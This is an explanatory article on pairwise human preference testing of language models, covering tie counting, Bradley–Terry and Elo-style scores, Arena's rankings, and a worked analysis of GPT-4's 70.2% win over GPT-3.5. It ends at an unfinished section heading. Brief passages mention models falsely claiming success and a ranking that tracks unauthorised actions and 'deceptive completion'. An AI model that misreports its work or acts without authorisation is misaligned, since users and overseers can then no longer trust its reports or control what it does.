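# Limits of Pairwise Human Preference as a Measure of Language Model Quality

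## How does a choice between two answers become a score?

Pairwise preference evaluation compares language models, the programs that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person reads two answers to the same request, each from a different model, and chooses the better one. Many such choices give the percentage of the time that one model in a pair is preferred to the other and, with enough models, a ranking. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), these rankings affect users' choice of model, company publicity, funding and developers' revenue, among other things.

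The statistical methods for turning comparisons into scores are much older than language models. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a theory of comparative judgment in 1927, and two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed how to rate competitors from their wins and losses. Comparisons came into use for language models largely through training. In its InstructGPT work of 2022, OpenAI paid people to rank answers to the same request and trained its models towards the highest-ranked answers. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023, used the same kind of judgment in a public contest between models.

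Developers already had benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. MMLU uses multiple-choice exam questions, and HumanEval uses short programming problems. These tests work well for the skills they cover, but Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that they often fail to capture open-ended conversation. A letter of condolence, for example, has no single correct answer to check against. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chatbot Arena* that a realistic test needs live, fresh and varied questions from users. LMArena, which operates the platform, later estimated that around 70% of each month's requests were new and argued that models therefore could not memorise the test.

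### One comparison

That Berkeley site was renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a request, or prompt. The site draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the four voting buttons available in 2023 and 2024: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and draws a new pair for the next answer.

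Researchers call this a blind comparison because the rater (anyone who judges, paid or unpaid) does not know which model wrote which answer. Blinding keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. Arena also lets visitors compare two named models of their choice, but those votes do not count towards the ranking, according to its *FAQ*.

A sound protocol also randomises which answer appears on the left, since position alone can attract votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May 2026 reports that after Arena began turning some one-model chats into comparisons, voters in those chats favoured the left-hand answer. They also favoured models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a correction for each bias to its scoring.

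The four buttons record two kinds of judgment. Chen and colleagues model a rater who perceives the quality of the two answers as q(A) and q(B), and has a threshold r below which no answer is acceptable. The rater presses "both are bad" when both q(A) and q(B) fall below r, and otherwise prefers the answer with the higher q. A vote for A therefore ranks A above B without measuring how far above, while a vote of "both are bad" means that neither answer met an absolute standard. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 blind votes, all between models that did not change over the period, and found that "both are bad" made up 17.1% on average.

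### Counting the ties

A preference rate, or win rate, is the share of comparisons in which raters choose one model's answer over another's. This definition does not specify how to count votes that choose neither.

Take 100 invented votes between a new model and an old one. Raters choose the new model 48 times and the old model 24 times. They call 16 comparisons a tie and reject both answers in the remaining 12. The same votes support several headlines:

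| Counting rule | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties and "both are bad" | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Count ties as half wins, drop "both are bad" | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Count ties and "both are bad" as half wins | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| Report every kind of vote separately | 48.0% | 24.0% |

The top row counts only decisive votes, meaning votes for one of the two answers, so the new model scores 48 out of 72. The third row gives each model half of the 28 undecided votes, so the new model scores 48 + 14 = 62 out of 100. Readers can't interpret the bottom row without the two figures it omits, 16% ties and 12% "both are bad". A company could truthfully announce that two thirds of raters with a preference chose its new model, or that the model won fewer than half of all comparisons.

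Counting each vote for neither model as half a win pulls the result towards 50%. If d is the new model's share of decisive votes and t is the share of all votes that choose neither model, the half-win rate is (1 − t) × d + t/2. With d at two thirds and t at 0.28, the rate is 62%.

This matters when analysts compare rates from different periods. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024 across fourteen pairs of unchanged models that voters judged often in both years. The share of decisive votes fell by the same amount, while the share of ties did not change. For a model that wins two thirds of decisive votes in both years, a rise of that size would lower the half-win rate by 1.3 percentage points, even though neither the models nor the raters' order of preference had changed.

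Scoring code has sometimes treated a tie and a vote of "both are bad" as the same result. A comment in the Hugging Face discussion *Human level representation?* quotes code that gives each model half a point in either case, so two excellent answers affect the scores in the same way as two useless ones. The converted chats that Arena has counted since May 2026 produce no ties, because Arena discards the votes of users who skip the choice and keeps only the decisive ones.

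### From votes to points

A preference rate describes two models. To put hundreds on one list, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper that rediscovered Zermelo's idea. It gives every competitor a single score and derives each win probability from the difference between two scores. If models A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

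Equal scores give 50%. A computer searches for the set of scores under which the votes people actually cast would have been most probable.

Models can be scored without comparing every pair. Suppose voters choose A over B twice as often as the reverse, and B over C by the same ratio. The scoring method multiplies these odds, so it predicts that A will beat C by four to one, or 80% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared them. This prediction assumes that one scale of quality fits every voter and every kind of prompt, which real votes do not always support.

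Only the differences between scores have meaning, so an Arena score of 1,500 can't be interpreted on its own. Ameli and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. The analyst therefore has to set the scale by fixing one model's score or the average.

Arena stretches its scores to the range familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In those units the formula becomes

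P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

People often call the results Elo scores, after the chess rating system. Fleisig and colleagues explain that Elo gives more weight to recent games because chess players improve and decline, while Arena's method assumes that a model stays the same and weights old and new votes equally.

If one model has 1,525 points and another has 1,507, the gap is 18 points. Dividing 18 by 400 gives 0.045, and 10 to the power 0.045 is about 1.109. The odds that the higher-ranked model wins are therefore about 1.109 to 1, which is a probability of 1.109 / 2.109, or about 52.6%. On average, it would win 526 of every 1,000 comparisons and lose 474. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64.0% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead to 76.0%.

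Gaps at the top of the real list are about the same size. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fifth with 1,507. That 20-point gap implies that voters would prefer Gemini to Claude 52.9% of the time. They would prefer Gemini to the fifteenth-placed model, which had 1,493 points, 54.9% of the time. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should win about 22 of every 100 comparisons with Gemini.

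The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties. According to Ameli and colleagues, the Chatbot Arena team counted a tie as half a win for each side. A 52.6% from such a fit is an expected score that includes those half wins, so it differs slightly from the share of decisive votes. The treatment of ties also changes the gap in points. If the invented votes above were all the evidence, the new model would lead by 120 points if the 28 undecided votes were dropped, and by 85 if they were counted as half wins.

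Statisticians have built versions that predict ties directly. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 adds a threshold, and the judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two competitors falls below it. Ameli and colleagues found that a single threshold for all pairs fitted Arena's data poorly, with errors of more than 10% on ties. Letting the threshold vary from pair to pair reduced the error a hundredfold.

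Every score is also uncertain because the number of votes is finite, so Arena shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, giving the best and worst places that the margins of error allow. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of models whose entire margin of error lies above its own. Arena treats two models as tied when their spreads overlap.

### Where the votes come from

Developers gather preference rates in three main settings, and the same percentage can come from any of them.

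Before releasing a model, a developer can pay people to compare it with the old one. The developer chooses the raters, prompts and instructions. Paid raters can also give finer judgments than a casual visitor would have patience for. For example, a comparison tool that NVIDIA documents offers annotators five grades from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", and also lets them mark both outputs as bad or skip the comparison.

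Public voting on Arena gives up that control in return for scale and variety. The voters are whoever chooses to visit, and they ask their own questions. Arena lists a public model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Developers also use the site before releasing a model. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* say a company may enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. If the company releases one of them, Arena marks that version's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

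The last setting is a product that people use for something other than comparing models. Pax Historia, an online game in which language models generate content, shows players outputs from different models side by side without naming the models. Its *Pax Arena Methodology* describes a Bradley–Terry ranking built from the players' choices. Arena has done something similar since March 2026, turning 10% of its single-model chats into blind comparisons. Users cast these votes in the middle of a task, and Arena reports that their prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding than those in its usual battles.

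Arena is the most visible of these operations. Its text ranking of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes. It also has rankings for images, video, web development and search. In a press release that January, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and over 60 million conversations a month.

The research project has since become a company. In September 2025 it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service for businesses, developers and "model labs" (LMArena, 2025). By December customers were spending at an annual rate of more than $30 million, according to the January release, which also announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The release lists OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all have models in the public ranking, among the organisations Arena works with. The company publishes its scoring code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*,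 and part of its voting data so that outsiders can recompute a ranking.

### Satisfied, capable or safe

Readers may take a headline such as "users prefer the new model 60% of the time" to mean that users are satisfied, that the model is more capable, or that it is safe to release. Arena's own publicity has touched on all three ideas. LMArena once described its leaderboard as showing which models people "genuinely prefer". In the January 2026 press release, its chief executive spoke of measuring "the real utility of AI", and the chief investment officer of the University of California, which had invested in the company, said that AI could not be "safely scaled" without a trustworthy measure of performance.

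A user is satisfied when an answer meets their own standard. Users can be dissatisfied even with the answer they prefer, so preference scores can rise over time without satisfaction rising. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Over the same period, the share of votes rejecting both answers went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

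Capability means what a model can do correctly, so measuring it requires checking the model's output against a correct answer, a test or an outcome. If two models calculate different amounts of tax on the same income, a rater may choose the one with the clearer explanation, but finding out which amount is right requires the tax tables.

Safety concerns the harm a model may do to its user or to others through what it writes or does. Evaluators look for particular kinds of behaviour, such as helping with a crime, deceiving the user, or taking steps that nobody authorised. In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate ranking for some of these behaviours, the Alignment Index. It uses sessions in which models carry out tasks for users, and tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion".

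## What does it mean when three judgments in ten favour the older model?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a blind comparison of the two on 5,214 prompts from real users. Human labellers preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts and GPT-3.5's on the other 29.8%. The labellers could have produced the same split if GPT-3.5 had been better at nothing, or if most people would have narrowly preferred it on more than half of the prompts. We therefore can't conclude from the 29.8% that GPT-3.5 was still the better choice for about three requests in ten.

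### How OpenAI ran the comparison

OpenAI took prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or to its API, which lets other companies' software use the models. It generated one answer from each model and sent both to human labellers in random order, without saying which model had written which. The labellers judged whether a response was what the user would have wanted, but they had to guess this from the text of the prompt because they could not ask whether the user wanted a quick fact or a full explanation.

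Before the comparison, OpenAI removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, such as sexual material, hate speech and personal information. It also removed very common prompts and short ones like "Hello, ChatGPT!". Dropping the short and common prompts probably raised GPT-4's share, since two competent models reply to a greeting in much the same way. The 70.2% therefore covers only the longer, less common and inoffensive requests that people typed into ChatGPT at the time.

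OpenAI's description of the test does not mention a rule for ties, the number of labellers or how often labellers agreed. Some of the 29.8% may therefore be ties rather than votes for GPT-3.5. The calculations below assume that each prompt received one judgment and that there were no ties.

The choice of opponent also made a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion document on safety, reports that labellers preferred GPT-4 to one version of GPT-3.5 70.2% of the time and to another, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 61.1% of the time, over the same number of prompts. The main text of the technical report gives only the first result. Switching to Turbo raises the older model's share from 29.8% to 38.9% and reduces GPT-4's lead on Arena's scale from about 149 points to about 78. If the Bradley–Terry formula held for all three models, labellers would have preferred Turbo to the other GPT-3.5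 about 60% of the time, which would put the two older models almost as far apart as Turbo and GPT-4.

Random variation in the prompts OpenAI collected explains very little of the result. The standard error of a share p from n independent judgments is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.702 × 0.298 / 5,214), or 0.0063. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.2 percentage points, for a range of 69.0% to 71.4%. Another 5,000 prompts from the same source would almost certainly have produced a figure close to 70%, but we still wouldn't know why 30% of the votes favoured the older model.

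### Exams with an answer key

The technical report also compared the two models on tests with marking schemes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% of questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 70.0%. On a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI placed those scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles of human candidates.

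The 90th percentile reported for GPT-4 on the bar exam is probably too high. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traced it to approximate conversions from a February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates were retaking an exam they had failed. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of first-time takers. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been graded. Even so, he called the improvement over GPT-3.5 an impressive leap.

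On other exams the new model did no better than GPT-3.5. Both scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They also got the same grades on six Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for college credit. On three of these (art history, environmental science and psychology) both got the top grade of 5, so the new model could not improve. On the two English exams both got a 2. GPT-3.5 scored higher on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, by 36 points to 30, a difference of one question in 25.

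A large gap in accuracy can produce only a modest preference rate. Suppose a rater checks only whether each MMLU answer is correct and splits the vote evenly when both models are right or both are wrong. If x is the share of questions that only GPT-4 gets right and y the share that only GPT-3.5 gets right, GPT-4's preference rate is x + (1 − x − y)/2 = 1/2 + (x − y)/2. Since x − y is the gap in accuracy, 16.4 points, the rate is 58.2%. GPT-4's widest lead on any benchmark in the report was on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 92.0% to GPT-3.5's 57.1%. The same rater would prefer GPT-4 only 67.5% of the time there, even though GPT-4 was trained on part of the GSM-8K training set. The 70.2% preference for GPT-4 is higher than both rates, so by this measure it is a large margin.

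OpenAI ran MMLU on the base version of GPT-4, but the labellers saw a version that had been further trained on human feedback. The difference probably matters little for multiple-choice questions, because the base version averaged 73.7% and the further-trained version 74.0% on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exams.

### Four ways to reach 70.2%

The exams show that GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 on most of the material OpenAI tested, though the two tied on some of it. They can't show what happened in the 29.8% of comparisons that GPT-3.5 won. The four scenarios below are invented, not estimates of what OpenAI's labellers did, and each produces a preference rate of exactly 70.2%.

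- World A has a slight edge everywhere. GPT-4's answer is a little better on every prompt, and any rater picks it with a probability of 70.2%. All the votes for GPT-3.5 are mistakes.
- World B has a clear edge on some prompts. GPT-4 is plainly better on 40.4% of prompts, and every rater sees it. On the other 59.6% the answers are equally good and raters in effect flip a coin, which hands GPT-3.5 half of those votes.
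- World C has perfect raters. They always recognise the better answer, and GPT-3.5 wrote it on 29.8% of prompts.
- World D has two kinds of rater. Eighty per cent of raters choose GPT-4 80% of the time, while the other 20% choose it only 31% of the time, perhaps because they dislike long answers. The average is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.702.

There is a little evidence for more than one of these. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4*, says the difference between the two models "can be subtle" in casual conversation and emerges on complex tasks, which sounds like World B. In an undated company note from Pulse Labs, raters who chose another model over GPT-4 complained that GPT-4's answers were too long for a simple question. That fits World D if some people consistently want shorter answers, and World C if the shorter answer really was better. The note gives no sample size and does not name the other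 model, so it is weak evidence for either.

A second rater would separate some of these worlds. For each prompt, let q be the share of raters who would choose GPT-3.5. One vote per prompt can only estimate the average of q, which is 0.298. If two raters independently judge the same pair of answers, the chance that both choose GPT-3.5 is q². Averaged over all prompts, this equals

(average of q)² + variance of q = 0.089 + variance of q.

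The variance measures how much GPT-3.5's appeal differs from prompt to prompt. It is zero in World A and as large as possible in World C. The table shows the results a more thorough test would give in each world.

| World | Two raters choose the same answer | Two raters both choose GPT-3.5 on one pair | One rater chooses GPT-3.5 twice on one pair | One rater chooses GPT-3.5 on two different pairs |
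|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slight edge everywhere | 58.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| B: clear edge on some prompts | 70.2% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| C: perfect raters | 100% | 29.8% | 29.8% | 8.9% |
| D: two kinds of rater | 58.2% | 8.9% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

This would have taken little extra work. If OpenAI had sent 500 of its 5,214 pairs to a second labeller, both labellers would have preferred GPT-3.5 in about 44 pairs in World A, 75 in World B and 149 in World C. These counts are far enough apart that chance would rarely make one world look like another.

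A second labeller would not have distinguished World D from World A, because the results would be the same in both. Two raters drawn at random from a mixed population are no more likely to agree on a given pair than two identical raters who each choose GPT-4 70.2% of the time. The difference appears only when the same person judges more than once. A minority-group rater who chooses GPT-3.5 has a 69% chance of choosing it again, while a majority-group rater has a 20% chance, so both votes go to GPT-3.5 in 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.69², or 12.7%, of repeated pairs.

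In this simplified case, the repeated judgments can be on different prompts. Over 100 different prompts, a majority rater would choose GPT-3.5 about 20 times and a minority rater about 69 times. If OpenAI's labellers each judged many prompts, the company could have looked for such a split in its existing records.

World D also shows why the 1.2-point margin may understate the uncertainty. The margin assumes that judgments are independent, but judgments from the same person share that person's tastes. If OpenAI had drawn 20 labellers at random from the World D population and divided the work equally among them, the choice of labellers could have shifted the result by almost nine points either way, however many prompts it used.

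### How often raters agree

We have no agreement figure for the GPT-4 test, so the best available guide is agreement in other studies, which varies a lot. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 expert votes on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and found that humans agreed about 80% of the time. Human raters in *TaP* (2025) also agreed close to 80% of the time on answers to 300 sampled prompts.

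Judges seem to agree less often on longer answers and more personal subjects. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a study in which three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts, perhaps because experts find it easier to agree where they can check a claim.

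Screening raters does not remove the disagreement. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, accepted only raters who had judged at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly. Four raters then judged each pair, with the option of calling a tie. Agreement between a rater and the others still ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the kind of task.

The lowest agreement rates come from conversations about feelings. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three raters agreed with one another on the better answer 57.6% of the time on average. One pair of raters agreed on only 49.1% of comparisons, slightly worse than chance.

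A little algebra shows what rates like these would mean for GPT-4. Two raters agree when both choose GPT-4 or both choose GPT-3.5. If each chooses GPT-3.5 29.8% of the time, then

agreement = 40.4% + 2 × (share of pairs on which both choose GPT-3.5).

Experts who judged research reports agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. If OpenAI's labellers had agreed that often, two labellers would both have chosen GPT-3.5 on 15.5% of prompts, so a second labeller would have confirmed about half of the votes for the older model. At 80% agreement, a second labeller would have confirmed about two thirds of them. At 58.2%, the level in Worlds A and D, the figure would have been 30%, the same as GPT-3.5's share of all votes.

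These calculations are conditional, since agreement depends on the answers as well as the raters. Raters agree more when one answer is obviously bad, and a tie button changes the chance that two raters match. Still, most of the published figures above fall between 58% and 80%, and at any rate in that range, a sizeable part of the 29.8% would disappear if a second rater judged the same answers.

Noisy individual votes can still add up to a stable average. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare different ways of placing advertising in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The halves matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.975 for labelled advertising and 0.966 for unlabelled. Repeating a preference test and getting nearly the same percentage therefore doesn't help a developer tell which of the four worlds it is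 in, because large random halves would match in all of them.

### Asking the same person again

Two people may disagree because their tastes differ or because their judgments are inconsistent. Asking the same person twice helps to separate these causes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 51 times (68.0%).

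These people contradicted their own earlier judgments about as often as different raters disagree with each other in several of the studies above. They were also judging answers to their own questions, which ought to be easier than guessing what a stranger wanted. Much of what looks like a difference in taste between raters may therefore be inconsistency within each rater. But with only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because only ten people made all the judgments.

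Participants seemed more likely to repeat a strong preference than a slight one. Those who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The groups contained 46 and 29 comparisons, so chance could account for the gap. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to test their models. In a simple choice between A and B, a slight preference for GPT-3.5 counts as much as a strong one.

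The 68% figure allows a rough correction for noise. A person who has a settled favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time will choose the same answer twice in 68% of cases, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Suppose OpenAI's labellers were equally unreliable and shared the same favourites. If GPT-3.5's answer was the favourite on a share x of prompts, its expected share of the vote would be 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x). Setting this equal to 0.298 gives x = 0.163. Under those assumptions, GPT-3.5's answer was the favourite on about 16% of prompts, and labelling mistakes raised its share of the vote to nearly double that.

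Mistakes give the less preferred model more votes than they take away. If GPT-4's answer is the favourite on 84% of prompts, a mistaken vote goes to GPT-3.5 on those prompts and to GPT-4 on only the other 16%. If mistakes are equally likely on both sets of prompts, they push any lopsided result towards 50%.

Raters can be much more consistent when asked a different question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the original. That is a lenient standard, but it suggests that people find it easier to say how far two answers differ than which one they want. The study also included 48 pairs of identical answers, and raters gave 46 of them the maximum score. Preference tests could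 use both checks. For instance, a rater who keeps choosing the left-hand answer when the two are identical is responding to position.

Repeating a judgment can't show whether it was right. A labeller who misses a false date once may well miss it again, and a second labeller may miss it too. Even the 100% agreement in World C could come from labellers who all share a mistaken habit, such as trusting the more confident answer.

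### Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a second 70%

Anthropic reported a similar figure in 2026, three years after GPT-4, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6. It said that users who tested the model early in Claude Code, its programming tool, preferred it to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, "roughly 70% of the time". Users also preferred it 59% of the time to Claude Opus 4.5, which had been Anthropic's most capable model in November 2025.

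These users had more evidence than OpenAI's labellers because they were working on programming tasks and could see how a model handled a whole session. Anthropic reported that users found Sonnet 4.6 better at reading existing code before changing it and less likely to claim success falsely. Such comments make it more plausible that the 70% reflects a real improvement in the model's work, although they are Anthropic's summary of what users told it.

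Anthropic also did not publish the number of comparisons, how it treated ties or whether users knew which model they were using. If the 70% came from 100 independent votes, the margin of error would be about nine points either way; with 5,000, it would be 1.3. If users knew the names, some may have favoured Sonnet 4.6 because they expected a newer model to be better.

The similarity between 70.2% and 70% is no evidence that the two improvements were equally large. In one test labellers read single answers to strangers' prompts, and in the other programmers used a tool. The tests also compared the new models with different older ones, and that choice can affect the result. OpenAI's result fell by nine points when it swapped one version of GPT-3.5 for another. In both tests, the remaining 30% is hard to interpret. A programmer who preferred Sonnet 4.5 may have had a task on which it was reliably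 better, or may have seen the new model perform unusually badly.

### What the 29.8% can establish

One vote per prompt sets very loose limits on how often the older model is better. GPT-3.5 counts as better on a prompt here if more than half of all raters would choose its answer. In World A there are no such prompts. If the coins in World B are tilted very slightly, just over half of raters would choose GPT-3.5 on just under 59.6% of prompts, while the overall preference rate is still 70.2% for GPT-4. The true share could be anywhere between these extremes, and 29.8% is neither its maximum nor its most likely value.

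Even if all the raters had agreed, they would only have settled which of two particular answers was better. OpenAI collected one answer from each model for each prompt, and a language model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt. GPT-3.5 may have won some comparisons because it happened to produce one of its best answers while GPT-4 produced one of its worst. To show that the older model handles a prompt better, a developer would have to generate several new answers from each model and have new raters compare them. If GPT-3.5 kept winning, the developer would have found a regression, something the new model does worse than the old one.

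The share is more useful as a forecast. If OpenAI had given another prompt from the same filtered source to another labeller from the same pool, the chance of a vote for GPT-3.5 would have been about 30%. That is good evidence that moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would not have produced a visibly better answer every time. The forecast would not hold for a different mix of tasks, and it applies to a labeller picked at random, so it doesn't show which model a particular user should choose.

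The 29.8% also does not show that GPT-3.5 served some group of people better. Such groups may exist, and some users later protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, by then an older model. But finding them requires a record of each person's choices over time, which a total of 5,214 votes does not contain.

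## Do preference rates follow what a model can do?

Preference rates follow capability well when one model is much stronger than the other. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's exams, and both OpenAI's labellers and Arena's voters preferred it. In Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026, the highest-ranked version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is 346th out of 427 models and the original GPT-4 is 307th. Later OpenAI models rank higher, with GPT-4o (May 2024) at 236th, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) at 152nd, and GPT-5.1 (high reasoning setting) at 79th. Among the best current models the link is much weaker, and a clearly more capable model may win no more votes than an older one.

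### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares that index with Arena positions on 22 November 2026 for six models, each at or near the front when it came out. Arena's software ranking uses only votes on prompts about software and IT.

| Model | Released | Epoch's index | Arena position, all prompts | Arena position, software prompts |
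|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 307 | 313 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 168 | 190 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 113 | 144 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | below 15 | 15 |

A Spearman correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when they match and −1 when one reverses the other. For n items it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. On software prompts, Astra ranks first of the six models on Epoch's index but third on Arena, while Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 each rank one place higher on Arena than on the index. S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the correlation is 0.83. For those three models alone, the newest of the six, S is still 6 but the correlation is −0.5.

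We can't infer how strong the relationship is in general from six hand-picked models, let alone three. But they do illustrate the familiar statistical effect that two measures agree more closely over a wide range than over a narrow one. This year's leading models span a narrow range, so the two measures should agree less closely for someone choosing among them than for someone deciding whether to replace GPT-4.

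A much larger sample also gives weak correlations among big models. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark averages with preference rankings for 4,364 models. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), the Spearman correlation was between 0.04 and 0.20, depending on which preferences were used. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, it was between 0.05 and 0.37.

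Those preferences, however, came from reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answers a judge would like. Some of the training judgments came from GPT-4, so the figures are only indirect evidence about human voters. Gutierrez and colleagues also found that the benchmarks contained more information about preference than plain averages showed, because a plain average weights every question equally. When they gave more weight to the questions that best predicted preference, the correlations for the largest models rose to between 0.33 and 0.71.

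### Arena and Epoch in October 2026

ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, published Arena's text ranking for 5–11 October 2026 with margins of error. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points. Below it, three Anthropic models had almost the same score, although they were some way apart on Epoch's index.

| Model | Arena text score | Votes | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,504 ± 3 | 79,415 | 155.6 |
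| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 40,026 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,501 ± 6 | 13,063 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | outside the top ten | – | 166 |

Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 are tied, and they have enough votes to rule out a preference of any practical size between them. If the two margins are independent, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so voters would choose Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 between 49.3% and 50.7% of the time. On Epoch's index, the same two models are about seven points apart. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap amounts to roughly six months of progress.

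The difference is larger for Astra. In the Epoch analysis *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives it the highest score on the index, 166. Another Epoch page gives 167, but one point is small compared with Astra's lead of at least ten over Opus 4.6. A separate index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first on 9 September.

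According to its changelog, Arena added Astra to the text ranking on 11 September, so Astra was eligible for the October top ten but was not in it. Tenth place that week required 1,494 points. On 22 November Astra was also outside the top fifteen, so it had at most 1,493 points, compared with 1,503 for Opus 4.6. On software prompts alone, Astra scored 1,527 and Opus 4.6 scored 1,537.

On coding prompts in October, ITHome reported scores of 1,542 ± 12 for Astra and 1,550 ± 6 for Opus 4.6. The eight-point difference has a margin of about 13 points, so either model could have a small lead, and we can't conclude that voters prefer Opus 4.6. Even at the end of the range most favourable to Astra, it would win only about 51% of comparisons with Opus 4.6, which was released seven months earlier.

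Part of the explanation may be that Astra is strongest at work that few visitors ask for. Lee's analysis gives it a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. But that doesn't explain why Fable 5.1, which was ahead of Astra on Epoch's software scale, did not appear in the top fifteen on Arena's software prompts in November.

Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ranked lower on Arena than its index score would suggest. Mehr News (2026), an Iranian news agency, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best text model in August, was 18th on Arena with 1,482 points, while Fable 5 led with 1,508. Their index scores were almost identical, at 162 and 162.5. Opus 4.6 scored about six points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the index but 22 points higher on Arena.

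Arena also ranks a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o 101st, ahead of GPT-5.2 (108th) and GPT-5 (113th), both at high reasoning settings, although GPT-5 set a new high on Epoch's index when it came out in August 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, another ranking built from people's preferences, has GPT-5 at medium reasoning in 24th place, behind the older Claude Sonnet 4 and next to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Arena puts 147 places between GPT-5 and that Llama model, so the two rankings differ on how much better GPT-5 is, even though both are based on which answers people like.

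### A mid-tier model against a flagship

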